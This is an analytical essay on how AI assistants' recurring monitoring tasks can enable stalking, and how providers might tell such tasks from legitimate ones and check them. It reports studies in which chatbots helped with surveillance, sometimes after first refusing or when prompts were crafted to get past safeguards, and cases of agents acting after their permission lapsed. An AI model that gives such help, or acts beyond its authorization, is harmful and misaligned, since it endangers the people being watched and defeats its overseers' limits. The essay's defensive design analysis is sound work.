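Similarly, researchers in a public authority who use automated monitoring tools to search for terms that criminals commonly use will not normally need authorisation, but they should consider it once they add a specific person's name. By that test, a monitoring task that follows market news is harmless, but it should be reviewed before it runs if someone adds a private individual's name.

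Under the code, people may also have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what they post publicly, because they didn't post it so that officials could secretly investigate them. That expectation is less likely when they post to a wide audience. Someone listed in a telephone directory, for example, can expect hardly any privacy in the listing.

None of this binds a private person, just as *Jones* and *Carpenter* bind only governments. There are good reasons for the difference, since the police, unlike a former partner, can arrest people. But the code is evidence that an institution can distinguish a brief look from sustained surveillance without setting a limit in days. It can do this because a senior officer can ask the investigator what the surveillance is for and refuse it if the answer isn't good enough, whereas no one has that role when a man sets up a monitoring task on his phone.

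### Data protection and the household exemption

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a public post about an identifiable person is still personal data. An organisation that collects it needs a lawful basis, must usually tell the person, and must give her a copy if she asks. If the runner had those rights against her former partner, he could hardly watch her in secret.

A woman whose former partner monitors her may have no rights against him under the GDPR, because it doesn't apply to what an individual does in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". The exemption exists so that people can keep address books and write to their friends without having to follow the same rules as a company. A man who keeps notes about his former partner only for himself would argue that this is a personal activity too.

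The EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had put details about her colleagues on a web page, and the court held that the exemption didn't cover information that anyone could read. *Ryneš* (2014) involved a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street and the house opposite. He wanted only to protect his family, but the court held that filming public space was not a purely personal activity. It added that his aim could still count in his favour under the ordinary rules.

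These cases predate the GDPR, but the wording of the household exemption has barely changed. Under *Lindqvist*, the former partner loses the exemption if he posts his file on the runner. A private detective can't rely on it because he works for pay, and an employer can't claim a household purpose for watching staff. The exemption doesn't cover a reporter either, but the GDPR requires member states to make separate allowances for journalism.

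If he keeps the file to himself, it is less clear whether the GDPR's household exemption covers him. His monitoring extends beyond his own home into someone else's life, as Ryneš's camera did, and his reason is worse. Yet the GDPR's preamble gives social networking as an example of household activity, and reading a page is very different from filming a street. A court that applied *Ryneš* to him would also have to explain why the ruling didn't apply to an aunt who follows her nephew's races online.

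The provider can't use the exemption because the regulation, according to its preamble, still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing. In principle, the runner could ask a provider whether it holds data about her, but to answer, the provider would have to search other users' tasks for her name and decide whether a reply would infringe those users' rights. Answering everyone would also reveal to some men that survivors are checking on them.

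### Suing the company that supplied the tool

Some victims have sued the technology company instead of, or as well as, the stalker. In April 2026 a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, that he sent such reports to people she knew, and that his harassment grew into death threats.

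The case depends largely on what OpenAI knew. The complaint alleges that an automated system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that OpenAI restored it two days later, after a safety team member decided the ban was a mistake. In November Doe reported him as her stalker. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but according to the complaint it took no action. Doe had no direct access to his chats when she sued, so her account relies on the reports and messages he sent and on his emails with the company.

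She is suing for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to someone known to be likely to misuse it. She also wants a court to make OpenAI warn people its records identify as targets. For monitoring tasks, that would be the most far-reaching part of the case, because the provider's warning may be the only one a watched person gets.

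On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order worked rather like a protective order, except that it bound the company. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, Volokh (2026) objected that the user was not a party and had no chance to defend his right to free speech, but accepted that OpenAI could have cut him off voluntarily. A narrower order that blocked only tasks concerning Doe would let the man use ChatGPT for everything else, but OpenAI would have to recognise those tasks.

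The lawsuits over Apple's AirTag, a Bluetooth tracker, are closer to monitoring. About three dozen people sued Apple, alleging that stalkers had used the tags to follow them and that Apple had been warned of the danger. In March 2024 a federal judge let three of them pursue negligence and product liability claims and dismissed the other plaintiffs' claims, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The three had alleged that serious defects in the tag's safety features caused their injuries.

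Two years later the judge refused to let the remaining plaintiffs represent everyone stalkers had tracked with AirTags (Mealey's, *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag 'Stalking' Victims Suing Apple*, 2026). By May 2026 Apple faced more than 30 separate lawsuits (MacRumors, *Apple Defeats Privacy Law Claims in California Data Tracking Suit*, 2026). People who sue separately must each prove what happened to them, and the runner could hardly do that without the task record.

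## How an assistant can tell legitimate monitoring from abusive monitoring

The plaintiffs in the AirTag and ChatGPT lawsuits had already been stalked when they sued. An assistant could act sooner, because the user has to describe a monitoring task before it first runs. But the assistant may have only one sentence to judge by, such as "let me know when Claire Hughes posts anything new", and it has to respond within seconds.

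If the acceptability of monitoring depends on its purpose and the relationship between the people involved, a one-sentence request may leave out most of what the assistant needs to know. The assistant can use its provider's rules and clues in the request, or it can ask the user.

### What the providers forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rule. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Users may not track a person without consent, for example by monitoring their movements, online activities or associations. The ban covers both monitoring "on an ongoing basis" and analysis of data collected earlier, so it applies to a daily check on the runner and to a single request to summarise six years of her race results. Users are also responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems.

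Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples of prohibited uses for agents, including monitoring people's online activities or movements "without notification or consent". The main policy requires consent, but a user could read this wording as allowing monitoring as long as the person knows about it. A manager who tells an employee that he will follow her posts has notified her, but she hasn't agreed to it.

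OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid users to monitor or profile people's "private or sensitive information" without authorization. The policy doesn't define those words, so it's unclear whether the runner's former partner may follow her public race results every day. He may if a public result is never private, but not if a year of results can reveal private habits, as the D.C. Circuit reasoned about a month of driving. OpenAI's separate guidance for its agent, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), tells users not to infringe on privacy but has no rule about following a person.

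Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. The policy predates Gemini's scheduled actions by six months. Read literally, it would forbid Google's own example of a fan waiting for an athlete's sneaker deal, which Google presumably doesn't intend.

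xAI has relied more on the law. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* lists spying, stalking and doxing among the illegal activities that users must avoid, and a version that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026 also bans stalking and doxing. The company's rules now appear as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, which still asks users to comply with the law. A ban on stalking doesn't help much with monitoring tasks, because courts haven't settled whether silently reading someone's public posts is stalking.

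The rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention scheduled tasks, though Anthropic's phrase about ongoing monitoring comes closest. The table shows the result of applying each company's wording literally to four requests.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man follows his former partner's public posts | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden |
| A survivor follows a violent man's public posts | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden, unless Google makes an exception |
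| A son follows the posts of his father, who has dementia | Forbidden, unless the father agrees | Unclear | Forbidden, unless the father agrees or Google makes an exception |
| A reporter follows a minister's speeches | Allowed as journalism | Allowed | Probably allowed |

The first two rows are nearly the same, so the rules as written hardly distinguish a survivor from the man she fled. None of the three companies makes an explicit exception for people protecting themselves, or for parents and carers. Anthropic's exception for journalism is circular, because it applies only if the journalism doesn't serve a purpose that the same section prohibits, and those purposes include tracking someone without consent.

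Anthropic's rule against compiling dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm" contains a better test, which is the user's purpose. Without the word "surveil", the rule would distinguish the survivor from the former partner, but an assistant would then have to work out why the user wants the information.

### What ChatGPT did with surveillance requests

An assistant may help with surveillance even when its rules ban it. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026), working with Nicholas Vincent, tested how ChatGPT responds to requests for help with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, the researchers entered 110 prompts on the public website without logging in, and one person judged whether each answer gave substantive help. Half the prompts were plain requests, and ChatGPT helped with 33 of those 55. It helped somewhat more often when prompts were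 designed to get past its safeguards.

The requests most like monitoring tasks asked for automated workflows that gather information about people and send alerts. ChatGPT helped with two of the seven plain requests of this kind (28.6%), the lowest rate of the study's seven categories. Seven requests are too few to show that ChatGPT is more careful about automated surveillance, since the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Some category had to have the lowest rate, and even if ChatGPT treated every category alike, a given group of seven requests would produce a result this low about 8% of the time.

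Most of the workflow requests also imagined a government or an employer watching a group, such as activists or staff, rather than a man asking for news of his ex-wife. ChatGPT only wrote answers, and nobody created a scheduled task or monitored anyone. The study covered one system, and the website didn't show which version of the model was answering. The researchers also refined their prompts by trying them on ChatGPT, so the 33 out of 55 doesn't measure how often ChatGPT helps real users.

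The content of the answers may be more informative than their number. Some began with a refusal and then gave much of what the prompt asked for, so counting refusals can make a model look safer than it is. ChatGPT also helped with all four plain requests that combined several kinds of surveillance. Hussain and Vincent concluded that it failed to recognise the extra risk of combining parts that look innocent separately. A task that monitors a private person is usually made of such parts, namely a name, a public page and a schedule.

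### What models make of a relationship

Research on intimate partner surveillance suggests that an assistant should be more careful when the watched person is the user's partner. But *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) found that most of the chatbots it tested would help justify digital abuse. The prompts, run on six chatbots in December 2025, asked for messages justifying various kinds of abuse, including tracking and monitoring, but did not ask the chatbots to monitor anyone. Four of the six, including Gemini 3 Flash, refused fewer than 1% of 1,600 prompts, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%.

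The researchers then ran 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the victim. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when the victim was the user's partner as when she was a stranger or an acquaintance, and Claude did so 10.8 times as often. The pairs overrepresented the kinds of prompt that the models had complied with before, so these ratios don't apply to requests in general, but the difference is still worrying. Claude failed most often on monitoring, complying with 9.25% of those prompts and at most 1.75% of the prompts for any other kind of abuse.

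One explanation the researchers suggest is that training texts about couples mix harmful behaviour with ordinary domestic life, which makes the harmful kind harder to pick out, but they couldn't test this. They found that all six chatbots refused nearly everything when the prompt began with a notice that the request would be assessed under the EU's directive on violence against women. The models could evidently recognise the abuse, but mostly didn't check for it without the notice. A provider could attach a similar notice to every new task that names a person, though Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether it would also make the models refuse requests from survivors.

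*AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (Mehrotra, 2026), published by Digital Trends in October, reported that chatbots could help stalkers spy on their victims. It was apparently based on *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori et al., 2026), which mainly studied how well four chatbots answer survivors' questions. But 54 of the study's 193 questions seemed to come from would-be abusers, including one about spyware for a recent iPhone. All four chatbots gave some help with such questions. Ruth and Aimee, which were built for abuse survivors, answered two-thirds of those the researchers checked, apparently four out of six.

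The two general-purpose models in that study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. The researchers also told the models they were helping a victim of abuse, which may have made them more trusting. An assistant that accepts whatever users say about themselves has the same weakness.

### Clues in the request

To judge whether monitoring is abusive, a model needs evidence from the request. It could consider who the watched person is, what the user wants to know, whether the user wants secrecy, how the two people are connected, and how often the task would run. Each of these provides some evidence but can be misleading.

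Whether someone is a public figure is a poor test of whether monitoring them is legitimate. Suppose one user writes, "Every morning, look for news of my brother Daniel, who has been missing since March." Another wants an alert whenever somebody posts a new photo of a certain actress, including where she was. An assistant that allowed monitoring only of public figures would refuse the first request and fulfill the second, even though the second tracks the actress's whereabouts. The first request may not be innocent either, since Daniel may have left to get away from his brother.

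Whether monitoring is abusive depends partly on how the person uses the information. A survivor who wants to know whether a violent man has come to Leeds is asking about his location, which seems more dangerous than asking what someone has published, but she has an excellent reason. A man who asks for every new article by a local reporter wants only published work, but if he sends her a threat after each one, he is using the alerts to time his threats.

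A request for secrecy is an unreliable sign of abusive monitoring, even though it sounds incriminating. "Check my sister's wish list every week, and don't let her find out" probably comes from someone planning a birthday. A controlling husband who wants to monitor his wife's public posts has no need to mention secrecy, because reading a public page doesn't alert her.

An assistant should pay attention to a past relationship between the user and the person being monitored, because former partners commit so much stalking. But such a request may be legitimate, as when a mother asks to be told if her ex-husband posts pictures of their children, which a court has ordered him not to do. A user can also hide the relationship. A man looking for his former wife can give her name without mentioning the marriage. Models do respond to strong clues when they have them. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, Claude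 complied 29 times when the victim had shown only implicit discomfort, but once when she had taken a defensive step such as blocking or reporting the user, though real users seldom volunteer that they have been blocked.

An assistant can always see how often a scheduled task runs, but frequency may be the weakest clue to whether the monitoring is abusive. A woman might have an assistant check a prison's public register every hour for news that her attacker has been released. A man who asks once a week whether his former wife appears on a new employer's staff page can do much more harm with the result.

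Legitimate and abusive monitoring requests sometimes have identical wording. Prakash and colleagues criticise chatbots for not telling survivors to set up alerts for their own names, which can warn them when someone posts their private information or intimate images. A safety adviser might have Claire Hughes type "Tell me when anything new appears about Claire Hughes", but her ex-husband could type the same words. The assistant could compare the name with the account holder's, but survivors often have good reasons not to use their real names online.

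Several clues together are much better evidence than any one of them. Few innocent people would write, "Find out where my ex has moved to, and make sure she doesn't know I'm looking," and an assistant can reasonably refuse that request without asking more questions. Such refusals will stop people who are candid or careless, some of whom are dangerous. Darren Zhou, for example, told ChatGPT about his plan to kill his former girlfriend. Refusals will be less effective against someone patient who has learned which words to leave out.

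### Why most flagged requests would be harmless

Suppose a provider trains a filter to weigh all these clues. Users submit 10,000 requests to follow a named person, and 50 of them are abusive. The filter catches 90% of the abusive requests, or 45, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950, or about 498. Only about 8% of the roughly 543 flagged requests are abusive.

The numbers are invented. As in the earlier example of scanning stored tasks, the share of flagged requests that are abusive is low because harmless requests outnumber abusive ones 199 to 1, while the filter is only 18 times as likely to flag an abusive request as a harmless one (90% divided by 5%).

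The same filter's flags are much more often correct where abuse is more common. If one in ten requests about former partners were abusive, two-thirds of the requests it flagged in that group would be abusive. This is a good reason to consider relationships, despite the example of the mother and her ex-husband. But nobody knows the real proportion, and a user can avoid being placed in the group by not mentioning that the watched person is an ex.

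A follow-up question can also improve the odds. Suppose the assistant asks all 543 flagged users why they want the task, and 80% of the harmless users give an answer it accepts, while 40% of the abusive users do so by lying.

| Stage | Abusive requests | Harmless requests | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the filter | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| Still in doubt after the question | 27 | 100 | 21% |

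The assistant now turns away about 100 harmless users instead of 498. But 23 of the 50 abusive tasks go ahead, because the filter missed five and 18 abusive users persuaded the assistant to accept their flagged requests. If the assistant had refused every flagged request, only the five that the filter missed would have gone ahead. Choosing between these policies means deciding how many reporters, carers and survivors a provider may turn away to stop one more stalker. A better filter makes that choice easier but doesn't remove it.

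### Refusing, asking and narrowing

Refusing a monitoring request protects the watched person best when the assistant is right to suspect the user. When the suspicion is wrong, refusal harms legitimate users to different degrees. A reporter may miss a statement that a minister deletes an hour later. A son who looks after his father has one more thing to check each evening. A survivor has to go back to reading her abuser's posts every morning, the part of the work she most wanted to hand over.

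An assistant that refuses a request also has to keep refusing in later messages. For *Dear Chatbots*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Sherman (2026) asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", without naming anyone, and all four refused. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to look, and both explained where to find people's addresses. Gemini named particular search services straight away, while ChatGPT named some only after a further question. Sherman also reports an earlier test by the technology site Futurism, in which Grok gave correct current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures.

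These were one-off searches, but the same thing could happen with a monitoring task. If an assistant declines to follow a woman's posts but then explains how to set up alerts elsewhere, its refusal does very little to protect her.

Asking the user to explain the goal is gentler, and ChatGPT also did this in Sherman's test. Some users will lie, but many people who monitor a partner, like the forum users Tseng and colleagues studied, think they have a good reason and will give it. An answer like "because I think she's cheating on me" is enough for the assistant to recognize the monitoring as abusive. A false answer also has some value, because it could later count as evidence that the user knew the true reason was unacceptable.

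A carer can answer the question in a few seconds. A reporter may have to reveal an unpublished story to a technology company. A survivor has to describe the abuse, and if her abuser knows her password, he may read her explanation. The assistant should therefore ask for as little information as possible. "Is this someone you know, and have they asked you not to contact them?" would be enough in many cases, and a survivor could answer it without describing the abuse. The question should also be short. In a study by Prakash and colleagues, 114 people with experience of technology-facilitated abuse rated chatbots' answers and complained 71 times that an answer was too long or overwhelming.

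The assistant can also agree to only part of the task. For example, it might report a man's court dates but not his location. That could be all a survivor needs while she waits for a trial, and it would suit a reporter covering the case. However, a user who knows a court date also knows which building the man will be in that morning, and the survivor still won't know whether he has started spending time near her home.

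A better way to narrow her task would be to tie the alert to one place that she names, such as Leeds. The assistant would tell her if his posts suggest he is there, and otherwise tell her nothing about where he is. This works well for someone in hiding, who knows which place she wants him to stay away from, but badly for someone searching for her, who would have to guess the town first. He could try one town after another, so the assistant would have to limit how often a user may change the place. If he already knows her town, the restriction gives her little protection.

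Carers and reporters can often accept a narrower task too. The son could receive an alert if his father posts bank details or arranges to meet a stranger, instead of a daily summary of everything his father writes, though he would miss dangers he hadn't thought of. A reporter who follows a minister's official statements rarely needs the family photos. Sometimes, though, a minister's location is newsworthy, as when one who claimed to be at work was on a lobbyist's yacht.

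Narrowing spares the assistant from having to decide whether the user is lying, which is a large advantage given the arithmetic above. The 498 harmless users get most of what they wanted, and the 45 abusive ones get less that they could use to do harm. This works only if later runs stay within the limit, which the provider would have to check separately.

### Requiring consent or giving notice

Anthropic's and Google's rules make consent the main test, and an assistant could enforce it by asking the watched person before it starts. This is easy when two friends want to follow each other's race results. A father whose son wants to monitor him could agree while he is still well enough to understand the question. Later, the decision might fall to that same son, as with cameras in nursing homes.

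Asking for consent doesn't work for the other users. A minister could veto any reporter's task, and a survivor can't safely ask. A consent request is also a message, so a man whose former partner has blocked him everywhere could use the assistant to reach her by asking for her consent every week.

Requiring notice is less demanding than requiring consent, since the watched person learns about the task but can't forbid it. It suits the parent of a teenager quite well, because a parent who would be ashamed to tell the teenager about the task might not create it. For a survivor monitoring an abuser, however, notice could be the most dangerous response. The experts in Prakash and colleagues' study counted 88 cases in which a chatbot's answer lacked a needed warning about tipping off the abuser, and the survivors surveyed raised the fear of provoking him 72 times. An assistant that notified him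 automatically would be doing what the experts wanted chatbots to warn against. Notice could also let a reporter's subject delete the monitored page before the story ran.

| Response | Cost to a survivor | Cost to a carer | Cost to a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Has to read the man's posts herself | Has to check by hand | May miss a deleted statement |
| Ask why | May have to disclose the abuse | A few seconds | May have to reveal the story |
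| Narrow the task | May not learn that he is nearby | May miss an unexpected danger | Loses stories about where someone was |
| Require consent | Can't safely ask | Hard if the person can't decide | Gives the subject a veto |
| Notify | May provoke him | May upset or confuse the person | Lets the subject remove evidence |

No single response suits every case, so an assistant has to weigh the harm each possible mistake would do. Narrowing the task seems the best default when a request concerns a private person and the clues are mixed. Asking a question makes sense when the answer could change what the assistant does. Refusing makes sense when the request itself describes a search for someone who has cut off contact, even though the assistant will sometimes refuse a person with a good reason. Automatically notifying the watched person or requiring their consent is safe only if that person poses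 no threat to the user, which the assistant usually can't know.

To help people the assistant wrongly turns away, the provider could rely on someone who knows more about their situation. Anthropic already lets security researchers and life scientists apply for access with adjusted safeguards. A similar scheme could cover newsrooms and domestic violence organisations. A caseworker who had heard a survivor's history could then set up the task from the organisation's account without having to give the provider the survivor's name. Freelance reporters and the many survivors who have no caseworker would still have to persuade the assistant themselves.

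## Checking a task when it is created or each time it runs

A caseworker who hears a survivor's history learns what the situation is on the day she sets up the task. The task may then run for a year. In that time couples separate, courts issue orders and people move house, but the instruction stays as the user wrote it.

A provider can check a task when the user creates it, each time it runs, or both. At creation, the provider has the user's own words, and the user is there to answer questions. At each run, the provider also has what the task has found and any sign of what has changed since creation, but the user may be asleep. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes three points at which a system can verify an agent's permission, which are when the work starts, each time the agent reads something, and just before it delivers the result. For a monitoring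 task, the check before delivery is the most important because nobody can take back an alert that the user has read.

### One task from January to September

Suppose a man tells an assistant on 10 January, "Let me know whenever my girlfriend's race results go up." She knows about the task and likes it. They separate in March, and she moves away without telling him where. In June a court orders him not to contact her. In September the task runs again and finds a newsletter from a running club 200 miles away. The newsletter welcomes her as a new member and names the town she now lives in.

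| Month | Event | What the provider has from the check at creation | What a check at that month's run adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | He creates the task | His instruction, the word "girlfriend" and his answers to any questions | The first results |
| March | The couple separates | The same, now out of date | Nothing, unless he has told the assistant |
| June | A court orders no contact | The same | Nothing, unless he has mentioned the order or the assistant can read his email |
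| September | A run finds her new home town | The same | The town, and the contrast with months of race times |

The check in January would rightly approve the task. If relationship and purpose decide whether watching is acceptable, the task becomes unacceptable in March, but a check at each run would have almost no evidence of that. The March run returns a 10 km time, just as it did in February. She may have blocked him, but to the assistant a blocked page can look like one that failed to load. The provider could search his other conversations for signs of a break-up, but it would have to read what all its users write about their marriages.

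The court order is no easier to detect, because it is in the court's files and perhaps in an email from his lawyer. An order against contact also may not forbid him to read her results.

The check at each run provides strong evidence only in September, when the newsletter reveals where she lives and not just a race time. Even that doesn't show whether the couple has separated. If they were still together and she had moved for a job, he would already know about the move and would learn nothing new from the newsletter. The assistant therefore has good reason to withhold the alert and ask him a question, but hardly enough evidence to accuse him of anything.

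Holding back an alert is difficult. Some products let users open the saved results of past runs, so the provider would have to keep the town out of those too. And if the assistant pauses the task only when it finds something sensitive, he can infer from the pause that there is something to find, and look for it by hand.

### Why approval prompts miss this case

Many agents already stop mid-task to ask for approval. ChatGPT may need the user's approval to send a message or change data in another service, and OpenAI says the task then pauses until the user has reviewed the action. Claude Cowork asks for explicit permission before significant actions such as deleting files, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork can now handle all your recurring work tasks*. These approval requests would not interrupt the man's task, because it only involves reading pages and reporting to him.

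Approval prompts exist mainly to protect the user, who doesn't want an agent to email the wrong person or delete the wrong folder. Reading poses little risk to the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, recommends letting low-risk reads go ahead with narrow credentials and a log, and requiring fresh approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. That is sensible for office software, but it sorts actions by what they change. A task that finds a woman's home changes nothing itself, so it could pass as a low-risk read even if the man who set it up then drives there.

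Adding approval prompts for reading data wouldn't help much either, because the person approving them is the one doing the watching. Anthropic explains that Claude users can already set a connected tool to ask every time, in which case a scheduled task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. The watcher would have to choose that setting and then refuse his own request. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many prompts make people approve mechanically, so even a user with doubts would probably stop reading them after a week or two.

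### Permission that goes stale

What happened in March fits what Surapani and colleagues call authorization decay, in which permission that was sound when given becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. The agent may have finished the job, the user may have changed the instructions, or the material may have become more sensitive. A step that was fine at the start of a task may therefore be wrong fifty steps later. Credentials that expire after a set time solve only part of this problem, because they can still be valid when the reason for granting them has gone.

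Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found that AI models mostly carried on after their permission had lapsed unless notified of the change. The tests covered actions such as updating records, but did not cover reading.

It is less clear who would give such a notice to a monitoring task. In an office, the permission belongs to a user or a data owner, who can withdraw it. Here, the man still permits his assistant to run the task, since he wants the results at least as much as he did in January. His girlfriend's agreement to let him follow her has lapsed, but she has no account with the provider through which to withdraw it, and she may not even remember that the task exists. The usual remedy is to cancel a permission when a certain event is reported. Nobody would report it in this case, so the provider has to infer the change from the results or ask the man.

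The agent can change too. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an old permission still holds after the model, its memory or the phase of the task has changed. A task that began with one model may continue with a newer one, which might be able to work out where a photo was taken when the old one could not. The strictest rule in the paper cancels a permission after any change, so it misses nothing but also rejects many harmless changes. Under that rule, everyone with a parcel alert would have to renew it whenever the provider updated its software. A provider could instead recheck only the tasks that follow people, and only when the new model is much better at a skill such as locating photos.

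### What repeated checking costs

Checking every run gives a provider more chances to detect a problem, but also more chances to flag a harmless task by mistake. Suppose the check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs and these errors are independent. An hourly task runs 720 times in 30 days, so the probability that a harmless one is flagged at least once in that time is 1 − 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 51%.

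A check at creation can wrongly flag a harmless task only once. Even if it flagged 5% of harmless tasks, as the hypothetical filter for new requests did, it would bother far fewer people than a check on every run. But if it misses an abusive task, the check won't catch any of the task's 720 runs that month or any run after that.

Suppose the run check flags 1% of an abusive task's runs. The rate is low because most runs find nothing or find another race time.

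| Schedule | Runs in 30 days | Harmless tasks flagged at least once | Abusive tasks flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 4 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Daily | 30 | 3% | 26% |
| Hourly | 720 | 51% | 99.9% |

An abusive task is ten times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged on any single run. Over a month of hourly runs, it is only about twice as likely to be flagged at least once, so having been flagged at least once is a poor reason to stop a task. The number of flags is much more informative. An abusive hourly task would average about seven flags in the month, and a harmless one less than one. If the provider acted only after a third flag, it would catch about 97% of the abusive tasks and affect about 4% of the harmless ones.

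But with a 1% chance of a flag per run, waiting for a third flag would take about 300 runs on average, or twelve and a half days. That may be acceptable when the flags are for vague signs of obsession, but a provider whose agent has just found a woman's new address can't wait for two more flags.

The errors won't really be independent, because if a page hasn't changed between nine and ten, the check will probably give the same result both times. In the extreme case, it would flag the same 0.1% of harmless tasks on every run and never flag the rest. The total number of false flags would be the same, but they would all go to a few users, and a survivor who monitors a violent man could easily be one of them.

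Misses repeat in the same way. Tallam cites a test in which the permission system of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, missed 81% of violations in deliberately ambiguous scenarios. If a check fails because the material is ambiguous, running it 720 times on the same material won't help much. The 99.9% in the table is therefore far too high for a patient watcher whose task keeps returning innocent-looking results.

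Most hourly runs find nothing new, so there is little reason to check them. If six of the 720 runs had something to report and the provider checked only those, the share of harmless tasks falsely flagged at least once would fall from 51% to 0.6%.

### Designs between one check and hundreds

An expiry date is the simplest compromise. A 90-day limit would end the race task on 10 April, a few weeks after the separation. To restart it, he would have to make a new request in which he called her his ex-girlfriend, left out the relationship or lied. Expiry works best on people who have half forgotten the task, since an obsessive watcher can set it up again in a minute.

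Letting tasks expire can also hurt the people it should protect. A survivor who hears nothing for two weeks may conclude that her abuser is staying away, when in fact her task has expired. The provider would have to tell her clearly about the expiry, preferably before the last run.

Providers could also count runs instead of days. Tallam describes work by Parakhin, who argues for ending an agent's permission after a set number of operations, because a fast agent can do a great deal before a time limit expires. A time limit seems better for monitoring a person, because thirty runs might cover thirty hours or thirty weeks, and it takes weeks of monitoring to reveal a routine.

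Renewal goes further by requiring the user to confirm the task at fixed intervals and say why they still want it. The provider might ask, "Is she still your partner, and does she know about this?" If a couple separates at a random point between two renewals, the next one is on average half an interval away. For an hourly task, that means 168 runs over a week if renewal is every 14 days, or 1,080 runs over 45 days if it is every 90. But renewing every 14 days means answering 26 times a year instead of four, and people stop thinking about their answers when they are asked that often.

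The man can lie, but there would be a dated record of his false answer. Pausing the task every three months on fixed dates also avoids revealing whether the last run found anything. Repeated questions would be unpleasant for a survivor, who shouldn't have to describe the abuse four times a year. The provider could let her confirm her earlier answer with one tap, though this would also make lying easier.

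A check triggered by new kinds of findings comes closest to solving the September problem. The provider would compare each finding with what the user asked for. It would deliver race times immediately but hold a home address, a workplace, a child's school or a medical appointment for closer review. Few runs produce such facts, so false alarms would be rare.

Its weakness is that it can miss what several posts reveal together, because each finding may be of the expected kind. Suppose the newsletter had never appeared, but her last six results all came from small races within ten miles of each other. Each finding would be a race result, as he requested, but together they would let him make a good guess at where she lives.

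To detect that, the provider would have to review the task's whole history. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a similar failure, which it calls authorization drift. A user lets an office assistant check a calendar for free meeting slots. After finding some, the assistant searches related emails, infers a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. Its tool permissions allow each step, and only the whole sequence shows that it has gone beyond what the user asked for. The paper proposes comparing each new step with the original request and the steps so far, which blocks the email search before any message goes out.

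Unlike the calendar assistant, which drifts by doing new things, the race task does the same thing every time, and only its accumulated results change. In the work they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits how much information an agent may accumulate for a given task. So the design that best answers the aggregation argument is also the least developed. Another drawback is that the reviewing software has to work out the woman's town to check whether six races reveal it, and the provider has to keep months of notes about her for that check. A provider could keep less, perhaps only what it needs to avoid sending the same alert twice, but then it would have less to review, and the man would still have his old alerts.

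Finally, a provider could limit tasks about private people, for example by allowing only one run a week, excluding locations and requiring a fixed end date. These limits don't depend on the user's honesty, and a weekly digest would often arrive too late to tell a man where his former partner will be tomorrow. The same delay would harm a survivor who needs to know that their abuser is in town today. The provider would also first have to determine who counts as a private person.

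For tasks that follow a private person, the most promising combination seems to be asking a question when the task is created, requiring a reason to renew it every 90 days, and checking any alert that contains a new and sensitive kind of fact before sending it. The man in the example would have had to answer on 10 April, after the separation, and again on 9 July, after the court order. He would have had to lie both times to keep the task running until September, and the assistant would still have held back the alert from that month's run. Tasks that follow parcels or flat listings don't need these checks.

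### What current products document

Parts of this already exist, though providers built them for other purposes.

| Design | Documented example |
|---|---|
| Questions at creation | Claude Cowork may ask some before the user confirms |
| Optional end | ChatGPT end conditions; Perplexity expiration dates |
| Automatic expiry | Claude Code loops, after seven days |
| Periodic renewal | Gemini Enterprise, every 14 days |
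| Renewal with a stated reason | None |
| Check on new kinds of findings | None |
| Review of the whole history | None |
| Limits for tasks about private people | None |

The questions in Claude Cowork are about the schedule and the task, and a user can skip them by filling in a form instead. Expiration dates in Perplexity are also optional, according to Tom's Guide's *Perplexity has a secret feature that makes it a productivity powerhouse*. ChatGPT has a "Never end" setting, which OpenAI illustrates with a reminder of a mother's birthday. OpenAI doesn't say what makes a task inactive enough to pause.

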